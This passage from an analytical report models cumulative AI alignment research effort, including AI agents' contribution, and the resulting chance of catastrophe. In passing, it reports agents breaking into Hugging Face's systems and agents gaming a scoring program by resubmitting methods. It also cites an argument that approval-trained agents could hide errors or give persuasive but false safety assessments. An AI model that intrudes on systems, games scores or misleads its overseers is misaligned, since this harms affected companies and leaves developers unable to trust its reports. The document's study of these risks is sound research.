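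Coefficient attributes the urgency of its AI work to rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write code, and fast revenue growth at the leading companies, all of which led its head of AI grantmaking to expect powerful AI sooner. It is also preparing for a possible wave of new donors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its capacity to give rises with the company's value. Staff at other AI companies may also become donors. In spring 2026, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027 at 84 percent.

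The evidence is harder to interpret for the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within five months, Britain had announced its £100 million taskforce. Later in 2023, the leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund and OpenAI announced its own grants. Philanthropists reacted more slowly. Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023 was close to its average, and the large increase came in 2025.

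New organisations show no clear jump either. Those founded in 2023 have slightly more people in the 2025 count than those founded in 2022, but about 30 percent fewer if the AI Security Institute is excluded. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the interest ChatGPT created may have offset the loss of FTX funding, and two counts are too few to separate these effects.

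The incidents of summer 2026 are a second case. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient had already sped up its grantmaking that spring, and it attributes the increase to its expectations about AI progress and future donors, though the timing suggests the attack may also have contributed. The evidence of a link is somewhat stronger for Britain. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million in the context of months of growing concern over incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's Preparedness team, however, closed within weeks of the attack.

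If growth does respond to AI progress, a projection with one growth rate exaggerates the difference in headcount between early and late arrival of advanced AI. At 25 percent a year, the 604 researchers of 2025 become about 1,840 in 2030 and 5,600 in 2035, so three times as many people would be working on the problem at the later date. If the field instead grows 40 percent a year when advanced AI arrives in 2030 and 20 percent a year when it arrives in 2035, the headcounts at arrival are about 3,250 and 3,740, a difference of only 15 percent. These two rates are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how strongly growth responds to AI progress.

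Two things limit how much a faster start could help. The progress that attracts donors also raises what AI companies will pay for the people those donors would fund, so each FTE costs more. Money also takes time to become research. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years. If newcomers take three years to become fully productive, those funded by the money committed in August 2026 will reach that point in late 2029 at the earliest, too late for an arrival date of 2028.

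## Cumulative research effort by arrival date

Turning the 2025 headcount into the cumulative effort by some arrival date takes a growth rate and a little calculus.

### From headcount to researcher-years

Let L(t) be the headcount t years after the 2025 count. If the field grows steadily,

L(t) = L₀e^(rt)

where L₀ is the headcount in 2025 and r = ln(1 + g). In a short interval dt the field does L(t)dt researcher-years of work. Adding up these slices from 2025 until T years later gives L₀(e^(rT) − 1)/r. The total also includes S₀, the work people had finished by 2025, so

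S(T) = S₀ + L₀(e^(rT) − 1)/r

Nobody has measured S₀. The usual shortcut is to suppose that the field always grew at the same rate. Adding up the slices backwards from 2025 then gives S₀ = L₀/r, and the total simplifies to

S(T) = (L₀/r)e^(rT)

Since L₀e^(rT) is the headcount at arrival, cumulative effort is that headcount multiplied by 1/r. At 21 percent annual growth, r is 0.191 and 1/r is 5.2 years, so a field that has always grown at this rate has done as much work as its current staff would do in 5.2 years. At 30 percent, 1/r is 3.8 years.

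The table below starts from 600 technical FTEs in 2025 and uses annual growth rates of 21 percent (fitted to the constant-size backcast) and 30 percent (the rate between the two real counts). The no-growth column keeps the field at 600 FTEs and assumes 3,150 researcher-years of past effort, the total implied by 21 percent growth.

| Arrival date | No growth after 2025 | 21% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
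| 2027 | 4,350 | 4,600 | 3,900 |
| 2030 | 6,150 | 8,200 | 8,500 |
| 2035 | 9,150 | 21,200 | 31,500 |
| 2040 | 12,150 | 54,900 | 117,000 |

Assuming faster growth gives a smaller total for 2027 because it implies that fewer people worked in the field in earlier years. A field that reached 600 people by growing 30 percent a year had done only about 2,290 researcher-years of work by 2025, less than one that grew 21 percent a year. Its total catches up after about four and a half years, in early 2030. The growth rate therefore makes little difference for an arrival date of 2030, when any rate between 21 and 30 percent gives a total between 8,200 and 8,500 researcher-years.

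That result depends on past growth having been steady, and the backcasts suggest it may not have been. Their yearly headcounts add up to about 3,200 researcher-years by 2025 if every organisation has always been its current size, but only about 1,450 if every organisation grew linearly. Starting from 1,450, the total for 2030 falls to about 6,500 at 21 percent growth and 7,700 at 30 percent, so the growth rate again affects the total. Past effort matters much less for later dates. Replacing 3,150 with 1,450 lowers the 2040 total at 21 percent growth by only 3 percent.

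### The last years before arrival

Under steady growth, half of the cumulative research effort before arrival falls in the last doubling time, whatever the arrival date. The doubling time is 3.6 years at 21 percent annual growth and 2.6 years at 30 percent.

| Years before arrival | Share of all effort at 21% | Share of all effort at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 17% | 23% |
| Last 3 years | 44% | 54% |
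| Last 5 years | 61% | 73% |
| Last 10 years | 85% | 93% |

If advanced AI arrives in 2035, most of the alignment research done before then will come after 2030, mostly from people who had not joined the field in 2025. At 21 percent annual growth, the field would grow from 600 researchers in 2025 to about 4,000 in 2035.

Each year of delay multiplies the total by 1 + g. Moving the arrival date from 2030 to 2031 at 21 percent growth adds about 1,700 researcher-years, more than half of the field's total effort by 2025. Most of that gain comes from the size the field has reached by 2030. If hiring stopped that year, the extra year would still add about 1,560 researcher-years. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that slowing progress in capabilities could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. Two years would raise the total by 46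 percent at 21 percent growth and by 69 percent at 30 percent.

The calculation leaves out the risk during the delay. In Gan's model, running a dangerous system creates risk every month, and training a stronger one creates a separate risk that depends on how far capabilities advance. Spreading the same advance over more months increases the risk from running systems but does not change the risk from training. A delay is worthwhile only if the extra research more than makes up for the added risk.

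The multiplier also converts errors in the headcount into equivalent changes in the arrival date. At 21 percent growth, a headcount that is 10 percent too low has the same effect on the total as an arrival date that is six months too early. If the field had 700 to 900 technical FTEs in 2025 instead of 604, the correction would raise the total as much as delaying arrival by nine months to two years. Experts disagree about the arrival date by much more than that. But the definition of the field can matter more than the date. Counting only the 40 percent of researchers whose work on current models might pass as alignment research lowers the total as much as moving arrival almost five years earlier, and counting only the 2 percent who work on theory lowers it as much as moving arrival about twenty years earlier.

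### Averaging over uncertain dates

If advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, the mean cumulative effort at 21 percent growth is about 31,500 researcher-years, from totals of 8,200 by 2030 and 54,900 by 2040. The total by the middle date, 2035, is only 21,200. The mean is higher because effort grows exponentially, so far more work is done in the five years after 2035 than in the five years before. At 30 percent growth the gap is wider, with a mean of about 62,800 and a 2035 total of 31,500.

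Mean cumulative effort is a poor summary because the field does only 8,200 researcher-years in half of the cases. The right average for a model depends on the question. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, the model should average the logarithms. Under steady growth, the logarithm of cumulative effort S(T) rises linearly with the arrival date T, so this average corresponds exactly to the total effort by the mean arrival date.

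The value of one more researcher-year is roughly proportional to one divided by total effort. Cotton-Barratt noted that the right comparison when deciding whether to fund one uses the expected value of that fraction instead of the expected effort. This average gives the most weight to scenarios with the least total effort.

| Question | Average used | Equivalent total effort | Equivalent arrival date |
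|---|---|---|---|
| How much research should one expect? | mean of the totals | 31,500 | 2037 |
| What is the chance of success, if it rises with the logarithm of effort? | mean of the logarithms | 21,200 | 2035 |
| What is one more researcher-year worth? | mean of 1/total | 14,200 | 2033 |

In this example, about 87 percent of the value of an extra researcher-year comes from the possibility that AI arrives in 2030. Cotton-Barratt says this is because many people will be able to work on the risks of late AI, while only those working now can work on the risks of early AI.

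Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median arrival date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. At 21 percent annual growth, the field would have accumulated about 37,500 researcher-years by the median date and about 6,100 by the early end of the interval. That growth rate could not plausibly continue to the late end, because the field would by then have more than 100 billion researchers.

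Ord also discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, though he is often quoted for his most likely single year, 2028. He gives a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029, by which time the field would have done about 5,900 researcher-years of work. He gives another 35 percent to the following term, by the end of which the total would be about 12,700. He gives 24 percent to dates after January 2037, when the total would be more than 27,100. Planning only for the median would miss scenarios with very little research as well as those with several times as much.

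If the distribution of arrival dates has a long tail, the mean cumulative research effort may be infinite. When the chance of arrival is the same every year, the mean is finite only if that chance exceeds g/(1 + g), or 17 percent a year at 21 percent growth. Below that, cumulative effort grows faster than the probability of late arrival shrinks. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, or around 4 percent a year. An analyst who combines a date distribution like his with unlimited growth can get almost any mean by choosing where to cut off the tail.

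### A ceiling on the field's size

Projections of cumulative effort need to account for the field's growth stopping at some point. At 21 percent growth, the field would have about 10,500 researchers in 2040, and at 30 percent about 30,700. At $440,000 per FTE, they would cost $4.6 billion or $13.5 billion a year, even if costs per person never rose. A large industry could spend either amount, but both are several times the philanthropic funding expected for 2026.

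Suppose the field levels off at K = 3,000 researchers. This number is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real limit. On a logistic curve, a field that has 600 people and is growing 21 percent a year must have an underlying rate of ρ = 0.191/(1 − 600/3,000) = 0.238. The research done between 2025 and arrival is then

(K/ρ) ln[1 + (L₀/K)(e^(ρT) − 1)]

Adding the same past effort of 3,150 gives these totals:

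| Arrival date | Researchers at arrival, ceiling of 3,000 | Cumulative effort, ceiling of 3,000 | Cumulative effort, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 860 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 2030 | 1,350 | 7,900 | 8,200 |
| 2035 | 2,190 | 16,800 | 21,200 |
| 2040 | 2,700 | 29,200 | 54,900 |

The ceiling makes no visible difference to the total for 2027 and lowers the 2030 total by only 3 percent, but it almost halves the 2040 total. It therefore matters only for models with long horizons.

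The growth rate also matters much less once the field nears its ceiling. Without a limit, a field growing at 30 percent does more than twice as much work by 2040 as one growing at 21 percent. With a limit of 3,000 researchers, it does about 12 percent more (32,800 researcher-years against 29,200), because both fields are close to the same size in the final years. Delaying arrival from 2039 to 2040 adds 10 percent to the total, compared with 21 percent without the limit. Once the field is full, each further year adds about 3,000 researcher-years, a shrinking share of the work already done.

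The people whose guesses Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 seem to have assumed something like a ceiling, or at least much slower growth. The middles of his early and late periods are 35 years apart, so the median guess of ten times as much total work means growth of about 7 percent a year, and the highest guess, thirty times as much, means only 10 percent.

### When early work is worth more than late work

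All these totals give a researcher-year in 2025 the same weight as one in 2035. In 2014, Ord gave five reasons why the value of work depends on when it is done.

Nearsightedness is the reason to wait. People see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends a decade on a risk far in advance may work on the wrong part of it, or do what others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought specific research done when he was writing could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Waiting has a similar advantage in Gan's model, because later safety research may be more productive and its results have less time to go out of date, but it leaves the systems built in the meantime unprotected.

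The other four favour starting early:

- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more wasted work than correcting it late.
- Self-improvement: a skill or a better-run organisation pays off in every later year, provided it is cheap to maintain.
- Growth: early work can bring in more people or money. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work, until the people who are easiest to persuade have all joined and growth levels off.
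- Serial depth: some research has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on the first three of these and leave most research on specific risks until later.

To account for nearsightedness, suppose work done τ years before arrival counts for only e^(−dτ) of its full value. The weighted total is then L(T)/(r + d) instead of L(T)/r. If relevance falls tenfold over 25 years, d is about 0.092, and at 21 percent growth the weighted total is a third lower for every arrival date. Each year of delay still multiplies the total by 1.21, so the comparison between dates doesn't change. Useful work becomes more concentrated near arrival, with half of it falling in the last 2.5 years instead of the last 3.6.

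The strength of the effect is still a guess. Five of Ord's colleagues estimated for Cotton-Barratt how much more relevant present work was to AI arriving within 20 years than to AI arriving later. Their answers ranged from 0.5 to 3, with a median of 1.5. A tenfold loss of relevance every 25 years would imply a ratio of about 25 across the same gap.

If the field grows 21 percent a year, it will do 6.7 times as much work in 2035 as in 2025, so work in 2025 would have to be 6.7 times as valuable per person to match it. Ord thought labour spent on growing the field or improving its direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much, which would be enough. At 30 percent growth, the required factor is 13.8, so a tenfold advantage would fall short. But recruiting and training are part of what makes the field grow, so a model that gives recruiters a high weight and also projects 21 percent growth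 counts their contribution twice.

Serial depth is the hardest of these reasons to reconcile with a sum of researcher-years. If solving alignment takes ten successive steps of a year each, a field that does 61 percent of its work in the last five years has too many people at the end and too little time. The number of years before arrival would then matter more than total researcher-years. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

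Ord's advice also depended on the dates people expected in 2014. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare. A postscript added Cotton-Barratt's argument that some direct research should come early as a hedge against AI arriving soon. By 2026 Ord gave this more weight. He thought safety work was probably more neglected then than it would be later, and that in some cases this was a stronger reason to do direct work immediately than the risk that slower projects would finish too late. He still thought people in the field were underrating work that takes five years or more to produce results, including training students.

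Whether a training project increases total research effort depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of research to bring in one person who would otherwise never have joined, and the newcomer takes three years to become productive. The newcomer makes up for the lost year by the end of the fifth year, and any research after that is a net gain. On Ord's distribution, there is about an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives after that point. On Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030, it will more likely than not arrive before then.

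## Counting the research done by AI systems

A catastrophe model that counts only human researchers leaves out the alignment research done by AI systems. By 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) were writing code, running experiments and devising training methods at the companies that build them, and some were doing alignment research. The amount left out will grow each year if the agents keep improving.

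The obvious correction is to add a second term. If H(t) is the number of human FTEs at time t and A(t) is the labour of AI systems in human equivalents, the field's effort is

E(t) = H(t) + A(t)

McAleese's 604 technical FTEs are an estimate of H for 2025. Nobody has published an estimate of A.

### What a human equivalent would have to mean

For adding AI labour to the human headcount to make sense, one human equivalent has to be the amount of AI labour that advances alignment as much as one more average FTE would, given the people already in the field. Measuring this directly would require comparing a field with AI agents to an otherwise identical field with extra staff instead. Nobody can do that, so any estimate has to start from something easier to count.

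The number of agents is a poor measure of how much research AI systems do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is about 50 times McAleese's count for the whole technical field, but one agent may be doing a few minutes of a researcher's work or repeating what another has just done.

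Price is also a poor measure of how much research AI systems do. An agent in one alignment experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the same study earned $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the $440,000 a year that one FTE costs would keep about twelve agents running day and night, not counting the cost of the computers they use for experiments. This shows how much AI labour a funder could buy, but not how much research it would produce.

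A third option is to estimate how long a person would need to do the same task. That works for fixing a bug, but it overstates the gain when agents run hundreds of experiments that a person would have skipped as unpromising, and it gives no value to choosing a good problem.

Adding H and A in the formula also assumes that people and AI systems are substitutes, so 500 people and 500 human equivalents would do as much as 1,000 people. If agents need people to direct them and check their work, A depends on H, and an analyst can't project the two separately.

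### Agents that fix known alignment failures

The most direct evidence on alignment comes from an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme.

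Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the failure, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. The program disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

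For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a smaller trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The best result was 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

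For comparison, the team paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues reject a direct comparison between the hours worked by agents and by people. Judged by hours alone, an agent is about as productive as a person. The researchers' thirty ideas over seven failures, at up to eight hours each, come to at most 34 researcher-hours per failure, and five agents working for 6.4 hours come to 32 agent-hours. But the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while each researcher submitted one idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues suggest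 that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

The study supports a large value of A only for improving a model's score on failures that people already know how to measure. It didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research with no score to improve. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded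 the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

They rejected both drafts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the authors later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

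Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. It may still become outdated quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The agents' six days of work were equivalent to weeks of a person's time if the engineering counts, but to almost nothing if only a publishable answer counts. Any human equivalent therefore depends on what kind of research the field still needs. It is high if alignment mostly requires fixing failures that people can measure, and low if it mostly requires finding out what to measure.

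### How much of a laboratory's research AI systems lead

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed regular reporting on how much of its research is done by AI systems, in a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, completing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26 percent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

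IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's contribution. Claude was therefore rating its own work, and no outsider has published a check of the results.

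Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it can't be used as A, because it is a share of tasks, and the tasks that Claude leads may be the easy ones. An estimate of the speed-up in total output would be more useful, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has made one for Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems' own research probably caused most of the acceleration. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a doubling means that AI systems were adding between half as much research effort as the staff and an equal amount.

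Both figures describe research at one company, most of it on making AI more capable. The results of that kind of research are easy to score, which favours agents, so applying METR's estimate to alignment would probably overstate A.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

Suppose AI systems did as much alignment work in 2025 as 30 full-time researchers, or 5 percent of a human field of 600, and that this amount doubles every year. The starting value and growth rate are illustrative assumptions. Over T years, AI systems add A₀(2^T − 1)/ln 2 researcher-years, where A₀ is the starting value. Human researchers add the amounts already calculated for 21 percent annual growth, on top of 3,150 researcher-years of past effort.

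| Arrival date | Added by people after 2025 | Added by AI systems after 2025 | Total with past effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,500 | 130 | 4,700 |
| 2030 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 9,500 |
| 2035 | 18,000 | 44,000 | 65,000 |

On these assumptions, AI labour raises the human-only total by 16 percent for 2030 and triples it by 2035. From about 2031, AI systems would do as much alignment research per year as people do.

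The 2035 figure is extremely sensitive to the growth rate. If AI labour grew 50 percent a year instead of doubling, AI systems would add about 4,200 researcher-years by 2035. If it tripled every year, they would add 1.6 million. The starting value is also very uncertain, but it matters much less, since a third as much AI labour in 2025 gives a third as much in total. The assumed 30 FTEs grow to 60 by 2026, which is too many if only work like that in the Kirgis study counts. If METR's speed-up applied to the roughly 730 people the technical field would have by then, the 2026 figure would be between 370 and 730 FTEs.

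Including exponentially growing AI labour makes total effort depend even more heavily on the last years before arrival. For an arrival date of 2035, 73 percent of the work falls in the last three years, compared with 44 percent when counting only human work. Delaying arrival from 2035 to 2036 adds 75 percent to the total instead of 21 percent.

The human growth rate also matters less when AI labour is counted. Growth of 30 percent a year produces 49 percent more effort by 2035 than growth of 21 percent if only people are counted, but 16 percent more if AI labour is included. An analyst interested in late arrival dates would therefore learn more from measuring AI labour than from another headcount of human researchers.

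In the 2035 row, AI systems do the work of about 31,000 alignment researchers. Systems that good would presumably also be speeding up capabilities research, and they might already be capable enough to cause the catastrophe. The largest totals therefore describe futures in which AI becomes extremely good at alignment research while the arrival date stays years away, and these futures may be unlikely.

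### How much AI labour goes to safety

AI systems can work on capabilities as easily as on alignment, so A depends on how the companies that own them divide the work. Anthropic has published the only detailed figures. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and the safety share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Mint reports the same, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12 percent as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. If Soni and Mint are right, the safety share of Anthropic's AI-driven research is twice that of its research computing overall, but if EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent doesn't measure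 safety work.

The 6 percent probably understates safety's share of effort, because Anthropic classed computing as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally, and because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. Gan, whose model counts computing power instead of people, assumes safety gets about 9 percent of research computing. Anthropic's figure also covers only one week at one company, so it is weak evidence about the trend.

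In the illustration, AI labour on alignment doubles every year, so halving the safety share once delays its growth by exactly one year. A share that keeps falling does much more damage. If total AI labour doubles every year but the safety share falls by a fifth each year, AI labour on alignment grows only 1.6-fold a year, and its total by 2035 drops from 44,000 researcher-years to about 7,000. Competitive pressure in the industry could easily cause such a decline. A company could also raise the share sharply almost overnight by moving its agents to safety work during a pause, which would be impossible with people.

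### If people are the limit

Agents may produce more research than people can direct and check. At Anthropic, the review of code by people has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company cited Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

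p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. If p is one half, the field can at most double its output, even if agents do their half instantly, so A can never exceed H.

Applying that limit to the illustration cuts AI's contribution by 2035 from 44,000 researcher-years to about 14,000. It also makes the human count important again, because AI labour reaches the limit in about 2031 and then grows only as fast as the number of people. Human growth of 30 percent instead of 21 percent then raises the combined total by 54 percent, compared with 49 percent without any AI labour. The relevant headcount might be smaller than McAleese's, though, because it would include only people able to choose problems and judge results.

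There is evidence against a limit this tight. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets of runs performed about equally well. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. In a test of research judgement at Anthropic, models proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time. But Tom's Hardware points out that the company picked the 129 moments in the test because the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

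In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research is harder to check than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can usually measure whether a change worked, but nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system is aligned by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. Researchers have to infer alignment from indirect evidence, and people often misjudge such inferences. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some mistakes are still easy to catch. Chen's team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance.

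Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the work of many agents may contain little independent evidence. If the errors in n results have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging them is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand results are as informative as about ten independent ones. People share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same weights and training data to share more.

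They also describe how AI labour could do harm. Agents could produce a persuasive but wrong assessment that a new system is safe, and its developers could deploy the system on that basis. The formula for E can't represent this, because it counts every added researcher-year as progress.

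## From cumulative effort to a probability of catastrophe

The last step compares the cumulative effort with the required effort, D. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten, but an analyst can get a probability by placing a wide distribution on D and calculating how much of it lies below the effort the field will have completed when advanced AI arrives.

### A worked model

Suppose D is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between 3,000 and 3 million researcher-years. It then has a one-in-three chance of falling in each of three ranges: 3,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 300,000, and 300,000 to 3 million. The lower end is about the amount of work the field had done by 2025, so using it means assuming that this work was not enough. The upper end is a thousand times larger and is a guess.

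If E is the cumulative effort at arrival, the chance that the field has done enough is

P = ln(E/3,000) / ln(1,000)

For arrival in 2035 with 21 percent annual growth, E is about 21,200 researcher-years, or 7.1 times the lower end. Dividing ln 7.1 (1.96) by ln 1,000 (6.91) gives 28 percent.

| Arrival date | No growth after 2025 | 21% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 6% | 4% |
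| 2030 | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 2035 | 16% | 28% | 34% |
| 2040 | 20% | 42% | 53% |

If a shortfall always leads to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − P, or 72 percent for 2035 at 21 percent growth. That assumption is pessimistic, because developers might notice the shortfall and hold back, or the first dangerous systems might do only limited damage. If half of all shortfalls end in catastrophe, the chance for 2035 drops to 36 percent, and any change in P has half the effect on the risk.

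In the two columns with growth, the chance rises by the same amount every year. Under steady growth E = (L₀/r)e^(rT), where L₀ is the 2025 headcount, r the continuous growth rate and T the number of years since 2025, so

P = [ln(L₀/3,000r) + rT] / ln(1,000)

Only the term rT changes with the arrival date, so each additional year adds r/ln(1,000), which is 2.8 percentage points at 21 percent growth and 3.8 points at 30 percent. At 21 percent, the field does about 660 researcher-years of work in the first year after the 2025 count and about 9,500 in the year to 2040. Both years add 2.8 points because each multiplies the total by 1.21 and the model treats D as log-uniform. A field that stays at 600 people adds a smaller share to its total each year, so its chance rises by about 1.9 points a year until 2030 but only 0.8 points a year after 2035.

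The straight line depends on growth continuing. If the field levels off at 3,000 researchers, the chance for 2040 is 33 percent instead of 42. Adding AI labour that doubles every year, as in the earlier illustration, raises the chance for 2035 from 28 to 45 percent.

With 21 percent growth, the chance that the field has done enough is between 14 and 38 percent, averaged over Kokotajlo's forecast of the arrival date. The interval is wide mainly because P could be anything from 32 to 100 percent for dates after January 2037.

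### How much the range for D matters

The table below keeps growth at 21 percent and changes only the range.

| Range for D, in researcher-years | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 300,000 | 48% | 62% | 75% | 2.8 points |
| 3,000 to 300,000 | 22% | 42% | 63% | 4.1 points |
| 3,000 to 3 million | 14% | 28% | 42% | 2.8 points |
| 3,000 to 30 million | 11% | 21% | 32% | 2.1 points |
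| 30,000 to 30 million | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2.8 points |

Moving both ends of the range by a factor of ten changes the chance by 33 points, as much as twelve years of growth does. The first row gives a one-in-three chance that the field had already done enough by 2025, which few researchers would accept. The last row gives no chance of success before the late 2030s. Researchers who think alignment needs ideas that nobody has had yet might find that reasonable, and headcount data could not refute their view.

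### How headcount errors carry through

The effect of a headcount error depends on where the analyst got D.

An analyst might take D from outside the field, for example by assuming that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme and counting the people who worked on Apollo. An undercount of the alignment field then makes E too small but leaves D unchanged. If the true workforce has always been twice the counted one, the true chance is higher by ln 2/ln 1,000, or 10 percentage points, at every date and every growth rate. Delaying arrival by 3.6 years at 21 percent growth, or by 2.6 years at 30 percent, would raise the chance by the same amount.

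Counting errors are probably smaller than twofold. A field of 700 to 900 technical FTEs in 2025 instead of 604 raises the chance by 2 to 6 points. The definition of alignment research matters more. Counting only the 40 percent of researchers whose work on current models might pass as alignment research lowers the chance by 13 points, and counting only the 2 percent who work on theory brings it to zero for every date up to 2040. If the Apollo figure includes technicians and managers, any headcount compared with it should include them too.

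The other method infers D from the field's progress. Suppose an analyst judges that the research done by 2025 was a twentieth of what the problem needs. With about 3,150 researcher-years of past effort, D is 63,000, and a field growing 21 percent a year finishes in about 2041. If the workforce is actually twice as large in every year, past effort doubles to 6,300 and D to 126,000, but the field also works twice as fast and finishes in the same year. The headcount cancels because the finish date depends only on the ratio of future to past work.

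The growth rate doesn't cancel, so at 30 percent growth the same field finishes in early 2037, more than four years sooner. The next table shows the size of each error under the two methods. For the second method, the problem is assumed to need between 1 and 1,000 times the work done by 2025, again with every order of magnitude equally likely, so P = rT/ln(1,000).

| Error | Change in P if D comes from outside | Change in P if D comes from the field's progress |
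|---|---|---|
| Workforce twice the counted size in every year | 10 points | none |
| Growth of 30% instead of 21%, arrival in 2030 | 1 point | 5 points |
| Growth of 30% instead of 21%, arrival in 2035 | 6 points | 10 points |
| Growth of 30% instead of 21%, arrival in 2040 | 11 points | 16 points |

Inferring D from progress removes one error but makes the other worse. When D comes from an outside figure, faster growth also means that the field did less work before 2025, which offsets part of the gain. That offset disappears when D is measured in units of past work.

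An undercount cancels out only if each count misses the same share of the field. Suppose McAleese's 2022 count missed a quarter of the field and his 2025 count missed nobody. The true growth rate would then be 18 percent a year instead of 30, and the chance for 2035 under the second method would fall from 38 to 24 percent. A modest error in one count can therefore distort the estimate more than a large error shared by both.

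### McAleese's one point a year

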